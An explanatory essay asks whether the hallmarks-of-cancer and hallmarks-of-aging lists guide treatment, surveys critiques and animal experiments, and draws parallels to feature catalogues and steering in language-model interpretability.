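# Do lists of disease mechanisms guide treatment, and what does that imply for neural network interpretability?

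## What the lists are and what it would mean for one to guide treatment

The hallmarks of cancer and the hallmarks of aging are lists of biological processes that, according to the scientists who compiled them, underlie most of what happens in a tumour or an aging body. The journal *Cell* published the cancer list in 2000 and the aging list in 2013, and both have grown since. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, are building comparable catalogues of the concepts that a network represents internally and the computations that connect them.

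The practical hope behind all of this work is that knowing which processes produce a tumour, a failing body or a bad answer from a language model will help people fix the problem. But an accurate list may still be of little use to a doctor, and people can find treatments that work without consulting a list.

### The cancer list

By the end of the 1990s biologists had linked a great many mutated genes to cancer, and doctors distinguished more than 100 types of the disease. Hanahan and Weinberg (2000), in *The Hallmarks of Cancer*, proposed that this variety comes down to six capabilities, which most and perhaps all human tumours acquire on the way to malignancy:

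- self-sufficiency in growth signals: a normal cell divides only when signals from outside prompt it, while a tumour cell makes its own signals or has a receptor stuck in the "on" position;
- insensitivity to antigrowth signals: the brakes that hold a normal cell at rest no longer work;
- evasion of programmed cell death: damaged cells normally destroy themselves, and tumour cells have lost part of the machinery for doing so;
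- limitless replicative potential: normal human cells in culture stop after 60 to 70 doublings, because the protective ends of their chromosomes (the telomeres) wear down, whereas tumour cells keep rebuilding those ends;
- sustained angiogenesis: the tumour sets off the growth of new blood vessels, which it needs because almost no cell can live more than a tenth of a millimetre from a capillary;
- tissue invasion and metastasis: cells leave the original tumour and found new ones elsewhere, which causes about 90% of cancer deaths.

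On this account, tumours share only their endpoints and reach them by different routes. In about a quarter of human tumours, an altered form of the protein Ras, which relays growth signals inside the cell, sends those signals continuously. Other tumours reach the same state through other proteins. This matters for treatment because a drug binds to a molecule on one of these routes, while the list gives only the endpoints.

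Hanahan and Weinberg nevertheless expected drugs to follow for each of the six capabilities, some to stop early cancers from developing and others to cure existing ones. They compared the cell to an integrated circuit, whose behaviour engineers can predict from its parts. They thought biologists would have the cell's full wiring diagram in about two decades, and that doctors would then understand precisely why a given drug succeeds or fails.

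In 2011 the same two authors added two capabilities to the original six: an altered metabolism and the ability to escape destruction by the immune system. They also expanded a separate category, enabling characteristics, which are conditions that make it easier for a cell to acquire the capabilities. Genome instability, a raised tendency to mutate, already had this role in 2000, and they added tumour-promoting inflammation. *Beyond the hallmarks of cancer* (Niazi, 2026) recounts that Hanahan, writing alone, proposed four more candidates in 2022: phenotypic plasticity (the ability of a cell to change type or return to an immature state), changes in gene activity without mutation, the body's varying populations of microbes, and senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but remain in the tissue.

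Hanahan's latest review, *Hallmarks of cancer* (2026), sorts the material into four groups. According to the publisher's announcement, Cell Press' *A framework for understanding (and researching) what causes human cancers*, the groups contain nine capabilities, five enabling characteristics, seven classes of normal cells that support the tumour, and two examples of influences from the rest of the body. The ninth capability is phenotypic plasticity, according to *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2026), a guide from The Jackson Laboratory, a supplier of research mice. In *Chaperone-mediated autophagy as a regulator of hallmarks of cancer*, Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues (2026) mention the growth of nerves into tumours among the enabling characteristics, and fibroblasts, immune cells, blood-vessel cells and neurons among the supporting cells. The influences from the rest of the body are aging and obesity,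 and Niazi's summary adds a disturbed microbiome.

That makes 23 entries, compared with seven in 2000 if one counts genome instability. Hanahan writes that the framework's "attractive simplicity has arguably become more complicated", and he hopes that the four groups restore some of that simplicity. According to Cell Press, other publications have cited the 2000 and 2011 versions more than 75,000 times.

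### The aging list

Aging researchers modeled their list on the cancer list. *The Hallmarks of Aging* (López-Otín, Blasco and colleagues, 2013) proposed nine hallmarks, and the same five researchers raised the number to twelve in a second edition, *Hallmarks of aging* (López-Otín, Blasco and colleagues, 2023). The short explanations below largely follow *The hallmarks of aging as a conceptual framework* (Tartiere, Freije and López-Otín, 2024).

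| Hallmark | What happens with age | Listed since |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic instability | Damage to DNA accumulates | 2013 |
| Telomere attrition | The ends of chromosomes shorten | 2013 |
| Epigenetic alterations | The packaging and chemical marks that control gene activity change, while the DNA sequence stays the same | 2013 |
| Loss of proteostasis | Cells get worse at making, maintaining and clearing proteins | 2013 |
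| Deregulated nutrient-sensing | The mechanisms by which cells register a supply of food misfire | 2013 |
| Mitochondrial dysfunction | The structures that supply cells with energy deteriorate and give off harmful by-products | 2013 |
| Cellular senescence | Cells that have stopped dividing build up in tissues | 2013 |
| Stem cell exhaustion | The cells that renew tissues lose their capacity to do so | 2013 |
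| Altered intercellular communication | Signals between cells, some of them carried in the blood, become excessive, too weak or wrong | 2013 |
| Disabled macroautophagy | Cells recycle worn-out components less well | 2023 |
| Chronic inflammation | A low level of inflammation persists | 2023 |
| Dysbiosis | The community of microbes in and on the body changes for the worse | 2023 |

López-Otín and colleagues made the three additions by splitting existing entries. They separated macroautophagy from proteostasis, and they separated inflammation and dysbiosis from intercellular communication because that entry had become "too vast". They call the classification "inevitably arbitrary", since the processes interact. Other scientists have chosen different entries. *New hallmarks of ageing*, the summary of a 2022 meeting in Copenhagen, also proposed altered mechanical properties of tissues and errors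 in RNA splicing, but the 2023 edition includes neither.

Unlike the other lists, the aging list has explicit entry conditions. A process should appear during normal aging, making it worse in an experiment should speed aging up, and easing it should slow aging down and so lengthen healthy life. Telomeres, for example, shorten with age in humans and mice; mice with shortened telomeres die earlier; and stimulating telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, delayed aging in mice. On that evidence, López-Otín and colleagues judged in 2013 that telomere attrition met all three conditions.

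Most entries fit the conditions less well. In 2013 the authors wrote only that a hallmark should "ideally" meet them, and acknowledged that some hallmarks lacked support from any intervention that eases aging. The 2023 edition was stricter. It said the conditions "must apply", and that the "most decisively" important one was the chance to slow, halt or reverse aging by treatment. Yet the same edition acknowledges that, for damage to nuclear DNA, further causal evidence that reducing mutations or improving repair slows aging is still missing. Researchers dispute how far the hallmarks cause aging at all, and *Targeting the “hallmarks of aging” to slow aging and treat age-related disease* treats this as the key question about the list.

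Being on the list therefore means something different for cancer than for aging. A capability belongs on the cancer list because tumours share it and need it to become malignant. That concerns how the disease arises, so blocking the capability in a patient's established tumour may not help. The need also varies between cancers. Hanahan and Weinberg note in *Biological hallmarks of cancer*, a 2017 textbook chapter, that leukaemias may not require new blood vessels or the ability to invade. If an aging hallmark did meet its entry conditions, an effective intervention would already exist, at least in the animal where it was tried.

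Researchers in both fields have invited others to judge their lists by results. The 2013 paper on the hallmarks of aging gave its final goal as identifying drug targets that would improve health in old age "with minimal side-effects". The 2023 update described each hallmark as a point of entry for new anti-aging medicines. *From geroscience to precision geromedicine* (Kroemer, Maier and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding "actionable hallmarks of aging".

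### Catalogues of what is inside a network

A language model computes its answers through a long series of arithmetic operations, using numbers set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. Engineers can see all of these numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as program code. Such a specification would closely resemble the wiring diagram that Hanahan and Weinberg hoped for.

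A single neuron, the smallest computing unit in the network, is a difficult place to start because it often responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. A common explanation is that networks have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they give each concept its own combination of neurons, much as a piano with 88 keys can play far more than 88 chords. The combinations overlap and interfere with one another a little, but the network can still work because any one input involves only a few concepts. A feature is one of these combinations, a direction in the network's internal activity that researchers take to represent a concept or property.

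To find many features at once, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to represent the model's internal activity at a given moment as a sum of a few entries from a large catalogue. Training penalises it for reconstructing the activity inaccurately and for using too many entries at once. The entries come without names, so people or another language model look at the texts that activate each entry most strongly, guess what it means, and give it a label such as "legal language" or "errors in computer code".

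A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation, such as choosing which of two people in a sentence the next word should name. Features are what the network's activity represents, and circuits are the steps that lead from one feature to the next.

Researchers can use the catalogue to steer a model. While the model runs, they add a feature's direction to its internal activity, or remove it, and watch how the output changes. Steering doesn't change the model's stored numbers, so the effect ends when the steering stops.

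The appeal for safety is that if researchers could find the part of a model that produces false or harmful answers, they might correct that part and leave the rest alone. Testing a model from outside shows what it does on the inputs tried, but gives little insight into how it arrived at its answers. Bereska and Gavves mention the prospect of making models safer by strengthening their internal representations of honesty or harmlessness.

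A hallmarks list in medicine has a dozen or so broad processes, each involving many molecules, while a sparse autoencoder can yield thousands or millions of narrow features. An engineer can act on a feature within seconds, though it may be the wrong one, whereas a doctor with a hallmark still needs a molecule to target and a drug that reaches it.

### Five tests

Whether a list or catalogue guides treatment comes down to five questions.

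1. Does the list pick out a target?
2. Does it predict the effect of acting on that target?
3. Does the effect last?
4. Could someone who knew the list have foreseen the side effects?
5. Would researchers have found the treatment without the list?

A target is the specific molecule, or the specific part of a network, on which an intervention acts. "Sustained angiogenesis" is too broad to be a target. In 2000 Hanahan and Weinberg already counted more than two dozen substances that promote vessel growth and about as many natural inhibitors, so the hallmark leaves some fifty candidates. A researcher can act on any entry in a catalogue of features, but the labels may not identify the right one. Several labels may mention deception, and the feature that drives a deceptive answer may have some other label or be missing from the catalogue.

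Predicting a treatment's effect requires distinguishing causes from correlates, because only changing a cause changes the outcome. Grey hair, for example, is a reliable sign of age, but dyeing it does not extend life. A useful list should also give the direction of the effect, which can vary with circumstances. Tartiere and colleagues point out that cellular senescence protects against cancer and helps wounds heal in youth, but does harm when it builds up later. Removing senescent cells could therefore help or hurt, depending on when and where it is done.

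A drug that works at first often stops working because the tumour restores the blocked capability another way or relies on a different one. This is called adaptive resistance. Hanahan wrote in *Updated hallmarks of cancer guide treatment development* (2023) that resistance is inevitable if a treatment targets only one hallmark, and in his 2026 review he hypothesizes that targeting several at once would work better. Something similar happens in neural networks, where later parts of the network can compensate for a part that someone has switched off. This is called self-repair.

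The two medical lists are more useful for predicting side effects when read together. Lengthening telomeres is a candidate treatment for aging, but tumour cells must also lengthen their telomeres to divide without limit, and 85 to 90% of cancers do this by switching on telomerase. Anyone who had read both lists would check whether such a treatment causes cancer. López-Otín and colleagues address this risk, citing mouse experiments in which activating telomerase delayed aging without raising the incidence of cancer. In a language model, the corresponding worry is that a change meant to suppress one behaviour also damages something else, such as the model's general competence.

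Whether the treatment needed the list is the easiest question to forget. Drugs that block VEGF, a protein that stimulates blood vessel growth, fit the angiogenesis hallmark. But they were already in late-stage clinical trials when the list first appeared, as Hanahan and Weinberg reported at the time, so the list cannot have led anyone to them. Dates don't always settle the question, because a well-known list may also influence which projects scientists start and funders support. For a neural network, a fix guided by a list should be compared with easier methods that need no list, such as rewording the instructions or retraining the model on better examples.

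A treatment can therefore have a clear target and a predictable, lasting effect, without unexpected harms, even if a list played no part in its development. That would count as a success for knowledge of a mechanism, but not as evidence for or against the list.

Insulin for type 1 diabetes is one such case. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas stops making insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up sugar from the blood. In 1889 Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering removed a dog's pancreas and the animal developed diabetes, which suggested that the pancreas supplied something the body needs. In 1922 a team in Toronto injected purified pancreatic extract into a fourteen-year-old patient, and his blood sugar fell. The treatment replaced a single missing substance and had the effect that the dog experiments had led the team to expect. Each dose wears off, so patients inject insulin for life,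 but it keeps working for decades. The main danger, low blood sugar, follows directly from what insulin does.

The Toronto team discovered insulin without using a list of the processes behind diabetes. A list drawn up at the time would have included sugar in the urine and wasting of the body. Doctors were already treating the sugar with near-starvation diets, which lowered it, but patients continued to waste away. The team also didn't know why the pancreas had failed. Evidence that the immune system destroys the insulin-producing cells came only about half a century later.

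## The objections to the hallmarks lists as explanations

As the history of insulin shows, doctors can treat a disease long before anyone can explain it. An objection to a hallmarks list may therefore be that it explains the disease badly or that it guides treatment badly. Most published objections are about explanation. Critics say that the choice of entries is arbitrary, that some entries may be correlates of the disease rather than causes, that listing connected processes separately makes them look independent, and that important processes are missing. How much each weakness matters to a doctor is a separate question.

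### The cancer list as a model explanation

The most detailed criticism of the aging list comes from Gems and de Magalhães (2021), two biologists of aging who admire the cancer list. In *The hoverfly and the wasp*, they compared the two lists and asked what makes the cancer list a good explanation.

They answer that mutations in many different genes can start many different cancers, but only through a few capabilities. One mutation, for example, makes the gene *bcl-2* overactive, which lets the cell resist programmed death. A biologist can see from this scheme why two tumours with no mutation in common behave alike, and can study a handful of capabilities instead of every pairing of mutation and tumour.

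Gems and de Magalhães argue that the aging list resembles this explanation but lacks its content. López-Otín and colleagues published the list in the same journal as the cancer list, with a similar title and a similar ring-shaped diagram. The hoverfly in the title of Gems and de Magalhães's paper is a harmless insect with the stripes of a wasp, although they don't believe anyone meant the resemblance between the lists to deceive. They wrote before the 2023 edition, so their five objections are to the nine original hallmarks.

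### Five objections to the aging list

Most biologists accept that cancer starts with mutation. López-Otín and colleagues gave cellular damage the same role in aging, and wrote in 2013 that scientists widely considered its accumulation the general cause. Gems and de Magalhães object that this was already in doubt. A popular version of the idea attributed aging to reactive oxygen species, by-products of the cell's energy supply that can damage its other components, but experiments had seriously weakened it by the late 2000s. Other experiments pointed to genes that promote growth, such as those for insulin signalling and for mTOR, a protein that adjusts growth to the supply of food. Animals live longer when these genes are less active. The genes do harm late in life by working normally, without being damaged. Blagosklonny (2022), in *Hallmarks of cancer and hallmarks of aging*, built a rival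 list on this idea. He argues that the signals that drive growth in youth stay too strong in adulthood and cause the diseases of old age, and that aging is the sum of those diseases.

This objection refutes the claim that damage is the one root cause of aging, but it doesn't show that damage is unimportant in people. Gems and de Magalhães both work on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, in which DNA damage seems to contribute little to aging. They accept that DNA damage is an important driver of cancer in mammals, and that the balance of causes differs between species and even between tissues. Faulty DNA repair can produce syndromes that resemble accelerated aging in both humans and mice.

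Gems and de Magalhães also find the choice of hallmarks "somewhat arbitrary". They compare the hallmarks to cities on a map of the United States, marking where large, well-funded groups of researchers happen to work. They suggest that in earlier decades the list might have included free radicals, a fast metabolism or errors in protein production. The 2013 list could also have included inflammation, hormonal changes, the decline of the immune system and mechanical wear. The "seven pillars" of aging, a rival list that Kennedy and colleagues proposed in 2014, shares only three entries with the nine hallmarks: proteostasis, epigenetics, and stem cells and regeneration. Gems and de Magalhães acknowledge that some of the other entries are similar but have different names.

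Tartiere and colleagues, who include López-Otín, disagree. They find "remarkable coincidences" between the hallmarks and the lists that other groups drew up later, and they describe their own list as open to change as new evidence appears. Two of the omissions that Gems and de Magalhães named, inflammation and dysbiosis, became hallmarks in 2023.

The entry conditions also exclude some candidates. Several researchers have proposed cell enlargement as a hallmark, because many cells grow larger with age, and because enlarging cells in culture speeds up their aging while shrinking them rejuvenates them. Tartiere and colleagues doubt this proposal. Some of the shrinking experiments used rapamycin, a drug that inhibits mTOR and has many other effects, so the smaller size may not have been what helped. They also point out that neurons are larger in humans than in mice, although humans live far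 longer. They leave out errors in RNA processing too, for lack of evidence that changing it speeds up or slows aging in living animals.

New hallmarks must meet a standard that genomic instability, one of the original hallmarks, has not fully met. A process's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence against it as a treatment target. Someone looking for a drug target in 2014 would have been wrong to dismiss inflammation just because the list had no separate entry for it.

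López-Otín and colleagues also ranked the hallmarks by their place in a causal chain. Primary hallmarks, such as genomic instability and telomere attrition, cause the initial damage. Antagonistic hallmarks, such as cellular senescence, protect the body at low levels but harm it at high levels. They become harmful partly because of the primary damage. Integrative hallmarks, such as stem cell exhaustion, appear once the body can no longer compensate. A correct ranking would help drug developers, because intervening near the start of the chain should prevent more of the later damage.

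Gems and de Magalhães find little support for the causal order in the hallmarks scheme. The scheme classes epigenetic alterations as primary but does not explain what causes them. It places deregulated nutrient-sensing in the middle, as a result of damage, yet a single mutation in an insulin-signalling gene can markedly lengthen a worm's life, so the normal gene must have been shortening it. On that evidence, nutrient-sensing belongs at the start of the chain, and the word "deregulated" is misleading because the gene was working normally.

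The links between the ranks are just as uncertain. Damage can make cells senescent in a culture dish. In the body, however, senescent cells also send signals that make their neighbours senescent, and an aging immune system clears fewer of them. It is unclear how much of their build-up begins with damage, so a drug that prevented the damage might leave many senescent cells in place.

Gems and de Magalhães's most serious objection is that López-Otín and colleagues did not show how a few hallmarks could produce many diseases, something the cancer list does for tumours. In 2013, López-Otín and colleagues did not mention stroke, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and they discussed cancer only in general. Gems and de Magalhães blame a tradition in their field of treating aging as separate from the diseases of old age. Telomeres show why the missing step from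 hallmarks to disease matters. Studies of human populations suggest that both short and very long telomeres contribute to cancer and heart disease, but a doctor could not tell from the name "telomere attrition" that very long ones are a risk.

Later research has linked the hallmarks to more diseases. Tartiere and colleagues report that patients with Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease have alterations in all nine of the original hallmarks, and that the fatty deposits in diseased arteries show most of them from an early stage. But an alteration found in a patient may be a result of the disease. They raise this possibility for rheumatoid arthritis, in which anti-inflammatory drugs ease several hallmarks along with the inflammation. This suggests the arthritis was producing those hallmarks.

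### Causes, connections and research money

Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), who study ways to slow aging in animals, have since made a shorter case against the list in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*. They agree that the choice of what counts as a hallmark is subjective. They contrast the hallmarks, which record what a few authors thought they knew at the time, with the periodic table, which describes divisions that exist in nature. They expect the list to change more than comparable schemes in cancer or heart research, because scientists still know less about aging.

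Their second complaint is that many hallmarks plainly accompany age and decline but often lack evidence that changing them delays aging, even though such evidence is required for inclusion. Gems and de Magalhães had already given the example of epigenetic alterations. These changes follow age so closely that researchers use them to estimate it, and altering the genes behind them can lengthen life in invertebrates, but by 2021 nobody had shown that they cause aging in mammals. *Targeting the “hallmarks of aging” to slow aging and treat age-related disease*, by Keshavarz and colleagues, audited the cited animal experiments on a closely related point.

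This weakness harms treatment more than the other three, because a drug can affect a correlate of the disease exactly as intended without helping the patient.

Austad and colleagues add that a list encourages people to think of each hallmark as a module that a drug could correct while everything else stays the same, a view they call seriously flawed. For example, when cells get worse at maintaining their proteins, their mitochondria work less well, which in turn affects nutrient-sensing and cellular senescence. López-Otín and colleagues emphasised such interactions in both editions, as their critics acknowledge. But knowing that the hallmarks interact is not much help without knowing which hallmark affects which, in what direction and how strongly. Austad and colleagues say that the framework does not help predict this.

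The connections between hallmarks may even help patients. Rapamycin, the diabetes drug canagliflozin and a low-calorie diet each change many signs of aging at once, and Austad and colleagues suggest that these connections may be the reason. Such broad effects are useful in treatment, but they make it harder to tell which hallmark was responsible, because several improve together. Tartiere and colleagues see the connections as a reason to combine treatments, and they credit the list with helping researchers design such combinations.

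Austad and colleagues worry most about funding. If funders use the hallmarks to decide what is worth studying, they argue, less money will go to exploratory work, such as testing large numbers of genes or proteins without deciding beforehand which ones matter, and the next important process may not be on any list yet. They support this with reasoning rather than grant figures, and they have an interest in the outcome, since the measures of aging they propose in the same article come from comparing many kinds of long-lived mice. The aging list does have unusual influence, though. Gems and de Magalhães counted more than 1,000 citations a year for the hallmarks and about 200 for the seven pillars, and they describe speakers who open a talk with the hallmarks diagram to prove that their subject belongs to aging research. Austad and colleagues also grant that the list gave a scattered field a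 common language.

### Objections to the cancer list

The cancer list has critics of its own, and some of them reject the parts that Gems and de Magalhães most admire.

Lazebnik (2010), in *What are the hallmarks of cancer?*, used "hallmark" in its usual sense of a distinguishing feature. He pointed out that benign tumours share five of the six original capabilities, all except invasion and metastasis. Yet a benign tumour is usually harmless, he explained in OncLive's *5 Questions for Yuri Lazebnik, PhD*, because it stays in one piece and a surgeon can remove all of it, even when it is large.

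Fouad and Aanei (2017), in *Revisiting the hallmarks of cancer*, concede that even invasion isn't unique to cancer. In endometriosis, cells from the lining of the womb settle in other parts of the body and invade the tissue there, yet still look benign under a microscope. Fouad and Aanei nevertheless defend the list as a way to organise the properties that cells acquire as they change from normal to abnormal, whether the change stops at a benign tumour or goes on to a deadly one. They argue that it was never a test for telling malignant growths from benign ones. Hanahan and Weinberg's (2017) definition fits this reading because it refers to capabilities that enable "focal or disseminated growth", and focal growth is growth in one place.

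That answers Lazebnik's objection to the list as an explanation. His point still matters somewhat for treatment, because metastasis causes most cancer deaths and only one of the six hallmarks concerns it. But a useful target doesn't have to be unique to malignant tumours. Cells that have spread must still grow, so a drug that blocks growth signals can in principle help a patient with metastases, provided that the tumour depends on those signals more than healthy tissue does.

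Sonnenschein and Soto raised a more radical objection in *The aging of the 2000 and 2011 Hallmarks of Cancer reviews* (2013). They argued that Hanahan and Weinberg had built their hallmarks on an unsound premise, the somatic mutation theory, which holds that cancer is a disease of cells and begins when mutations acquired during life make a cell multiply out of control. Sonnenschein and Soto think that cancer is a disease of tissues. Cells normally restrain one another through constant signalling, and on their account a tumour begins when this signalling breaks down, with the mutations coming afterwards.

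According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cancer* entry, they also argue that the experiments behind the mutation theory, which use cells in a dish and tumours in specially prepared mice, are too artificial to show what starts a cancer in a person. For example, researchers often transplant human tumour cells into mice with a defective immune system, and whether a tumour grows can depend on which immune component the mouse lacks. Soto and Sonnenschein later concluded in *Cancer-causing somatic mutations* (2018) that such mutations are neither necessary nor sufficient for cancer.

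The evidence supports half of that conclusion. As people age, many of their surface skin cells carry as many mutations in important protective genes as breast tumour cells do, yet most of these skin cells are shed without doing harm. So the mutations are not sufficient to cause cancer, and a cell's surroundings must matter. But people who inherit a faulty copy of certain genes, including *APC*, *RB* and *p53*, tend to develop particular cancers at a young age. Their mutation is present before the tissue becomes disordered, which is hard to explain if mutations are only a consequence of that disorder.

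Fouad and Aanei would keep the mutation theory and add the role of the tissue. They observe that the list included a tissue-level process from the beginning, since angiogenesis involves normal blood vessels, and that the 2011 edition had a section on the tumour's surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Malaterre similarly argues that a description at the level of tissues can be more useful for some purposes without competing with one at the level of molecules. Hanahan later added supporting cells to the list, which brought it somewhat closer to its critics' position. The dispute also affects the comparison with aging, because Gems and de Magalhães praise the cancer list for its clear primary cause, which Soto and Sonnenschein dispute.

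A third criticism accepts the hallmarks but holds that they may not be present in every cancer cell all the time. Floor and colleagues raised this question in a 2012 paper, *Hallmarks of cancer: of all cancer cells, all the time?* On resistance to cell death, for example, Fouad and Aanei point out that cells in a growing tumour continually die by programmed death, and that tumour cells are probably more sensitive than normal cells to the signals for it. Otherwise most cancer drugs, which work by making cells die, would be useless, and tumours would grow to absurd sizes. The resistance belongs to the tumour as a whole, in which more cells survive than die. These deaths can even help the tumour by removing weaker cells and making room for fitter ones.

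Tumours also contain several populations of cells with different mutations, and a sample taken at diagnosis may come from only one of them. A doctor who finds a hallmark in that sample cannot assume that every cell in the tumour depends on it, or that the cells that survive treatment will. This matters more for treatment than the dispute over how to define a hallmark, because the few cells that don't depend on the targeted hallmark are the ones that can regrow.

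The list also doesn't specify the order in which the capabilities appear or how a cell acquires them, as *When DNA Mutations Interplay with Cellular Proliferation*, a history of cancer theories, notes. Blagosklonny considers the six original hallmarks genuine but objects that they mix levels of the body. Angiogenesis takes place in a tissue and metastasis in the whole organism, while limitless division can be seen in cells outside the body. The choice of cancer hallmarks is also almost as arbitrary as the choice of aging hallmarks. Fouad and Aanei regroup the cancer hallmarks into seven, and *Revisiting 'Hallmarks of Cancer' In Sarcomas* (Honoki, Tsujiuchi and colleagues, 2024) regroups them into six categories that differ from the original six.

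### Whether a poor explanation can still guide treatment

Medicine has often advanced without a unified theory. The philosopher Kincaid, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites with approval, argues that cancer research progresses through piecemeal explanations of particular causes, even though scientists have no strict definition of a cancer cell. A drug developer may need only one such piece, consisting of a target and good reason to think that changing it will change the disease. Whether the list succeeds as a general theory does not determine whether the developer has that target or that reason.

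Fouad and Aanei accordingly treat the cancer list's clinical value as a separate question, and are less confident about it. Hanahan and Weinberg matched classes of drugs to hallmarks in 2011, but many of these drugs have worked only for a limited time or in limited circumstances. Fouad and Aanei think the mistake is to see the hallmarks as separate and fixed targets, which adaptive resistance shows they are not. Honoki and colleagues are more positive, writing that therapies aimed at the hallmarks have guided the course of cancer treatment and that some, but not all, are now standard. A drug may fit a hallmark even though the list played no part in its development, as the VEGF blockers show, so only the history of the individual drugs can decide between these views.

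Gems and de Magalhães, who are critics of the hallmarks of aging, write that it "remains to be seen" whether targeting the hallmarks is a sound way to develop therapies. They recommend the 2013 paper to students as an overview and see two practical uses for the list. Scientists testing a drug can check whether it improves several hallmarks at once, and scientists studying a particular disease of old age can search the list for possible causes. Neither use requires the list to be a good theory of aging, since a checklist can be helpful even if it is incomplete and its items are in no particular order.

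Tartiere and colleagues give examples of such uses. Anne Brunet's group used the list to plan a study of aging in the African turquoise killifish, which lives only four to six months in the laboratory. The group altered genes connected with each of the nine original hallmarks and observed the consequences. Another team used the hallmarks as measurements when testing partial reprogramming, a technique that briefly switches on four genes to make cells more youthful. The team first checked that it improved several hallmarks in cells from mice with an accelerated-aging disorder, and then found that such mice lived longer when treated. The evidence in favour of reprogramming is the longer life of the mice, however. If the hallmarks had improved but the mice had lived no longer, the treatment would have failed.

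Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a rival programme that Aubrey de Grey and colleagues set out in 2002, does not try to explain aging. It divides aging into types of damage and proposes a repair for each. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) compares the two approaches. SENS began with nine types of damage, including cell loss and cell senescence, and later reduced them to seven by folding the aging of the hormonal and immune systems into the others. Its supporters compare the body to a car, which a mechanic can keep running by replacing worn parts without a theory of how they wear out. De Grey thinks even a precise definition of aging is unnecessary.

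The hallmarks and SENS lists overlap considerably, and de Grey himself has argued that they match closely, but they define their entries differently. *Do the Hallmarks of Aging Make SENS?*, an article on the website Lifespan.io, notes that the hallmarks describe processes, such as the growing instability of the genome, and that "genetic damage" in this sense can include changes that are still reversible. SENS instead lists accumulated damage. An entry defined this way comes closer to naming a target, because it specifies what a treatment should remove or replace.

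This approach accepts a weaker standard of evidence. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González report that supporters of SENS mainly ask whether a treatment reduces the damage, usually in animals, and tend to blame a lack of funding when the evidence is thin. López-Otín and colleagues also want to know how a treatment works, partly because this helps them foresee side effects. Critics of SENS complain that nobody has demonstrated its proposals in complex organisms. De Grey's approach doesn't require a theory of why damage occurs, but it does assume that damage is what makes people ill. If the growth signals that Gems and de Magalhães describe are a separate cause, a body with every type of damage repaired would still age from the activity of its normal genes.

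## Animal experiments on the listed mechanisms of aging

Biologists can test a proposed cause of aging by changing it in an animal and watching whether the animal ages more slowly. The criteria for the aging list call for this kind of experiment, and López-Otín and colleagues cited many. Most of these experiments used longer life as the sign of slower aging. But an animal can also live longer because a treatment postponed the one disease that would have killed it, while the rest of its body declined at the usual rate.

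### What the cited experiments measured

In *Targeting the “hallmarks of aging” to slow aging and treat age-related disease*, Keshavarz and colleagues reviewed the studies behind each hallmark on the 2013 list. They collected every gene change, diet and drug that had lengthened the lives of normally aging mice, flies or worms, and asked what those animals usually die of.

Cancer causes about 70 to 90% of natural age-related deaths in a range of mouse strains. A drug that holds back tumours will therefore lengthen a mouse's life even if it does nothing for the animal's muscles, bones or memory. Keshavarz and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mouse interventions on their list have known anti-cancer effects.

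That overlap proves little by itself, because cancer risk rises with age and a treatment that slowed aging would also delay cancer. Keshavarz and colleagues therefore looked for experiments in which aging plays no part. Researchers can give young mice tumours with chemicals, radiation or transplanted cells. All of these interventions had worked against such tumours, and 93% had also worked against cancer cells in a dish. A direct effect on tumours would be enough to explain the longer lives. The mice may also have aged more slowly, but we can't tell that from their lifespans.

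A similar problem arises in flies and worms. The gut often fails in old flies because its stem cells multiply too fast, and several groups have lengthened flies' lives by altering genes only in those cells. Many worms die when the pharynx, the muscular tube they feed with, becomes infected or wastes away, and some well-known long-lived mutants die this way later or less often.

Keshavarz and colleagues also doubt that many of the animals were suitable. About two thirds of the studies cited for genomic instability used models with a weak or unclear link to normal aging, and the shares for cellular senescence and stem cell exhaustion were only slightly lower. These models include irradiated mice, mice made obese by diet, and mice with versions of human syndromes that resemble accelerated aging. People with Werner syndrome, for example, go grey and develop cataracts early, but they don't lose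 their mental abilities early, and they tend to get tumours that are rare in normal aging. A treatment that helps a mouse with such a condition may only be correcting that condition, not slowing normal aging.

The choice of animal matters a lot in experiments on telomeres, which López-Otín and colleagues thought met all three entry conditions. Mice have much longer telomeres than humans and don't seem to run short of them in a normal life. When researchers bred mice without working telomerase, the first generation was healthy on most measures. Lifespan fell only after several generations of breeding had shortened the telomeres, and those mice had skin ulcers, infertility and gut lesions, which is not how mice or people usually age. The experiment therefore shows that extremely short telomeres are harmful, but not whether ordinary shortening causes aging.

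### Slower decline or a higher starting point

Even a study that measures health directly can mislead if it includes only old animals. Suppose untreated young mice average 100 on a strength test and untreated old mice average 60. Two treatments each raise the old mice's average to 70.

| Invented strength scores | Young mice | Old mice | Loss with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100 | 60 | 40 |
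| Treatment A | 110 | 70 | 40 |
| Treatment B | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Both treatments add 10 points in old mice, so testing only old mice cannot distinguish them. Treatment A also adds 10 points in young mice, which have not begun to weaken, and the treated mice then lose 40 points as they age, just as untreated mice do. This is a baseline effect. Treatment B adds nothing in young mice, but the treated mice lose only 30 points as they age, which is a rate effect. The amount of slowing is the gain in old mice minus the gain in young mice, which is 10 − 10 = 0 for A and 10 − 0 = 10 for B.

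An old mouse with a score of 70 is equally strong on either treatment, so a baseline effect can be valuable. But if each group keeps weakening at the same pace as before, A's advantage will later still be 10 points, while B's will have grown. B must also be acting on something that drives the decline, which is what a hallmark of aging should do.

A third treatment might add 5 points in young mice and 15 in old mice. This pattern is harder to interpret because the treatment may have slowed the decline, or the old mice may have gained more only because they had been treated for longer.

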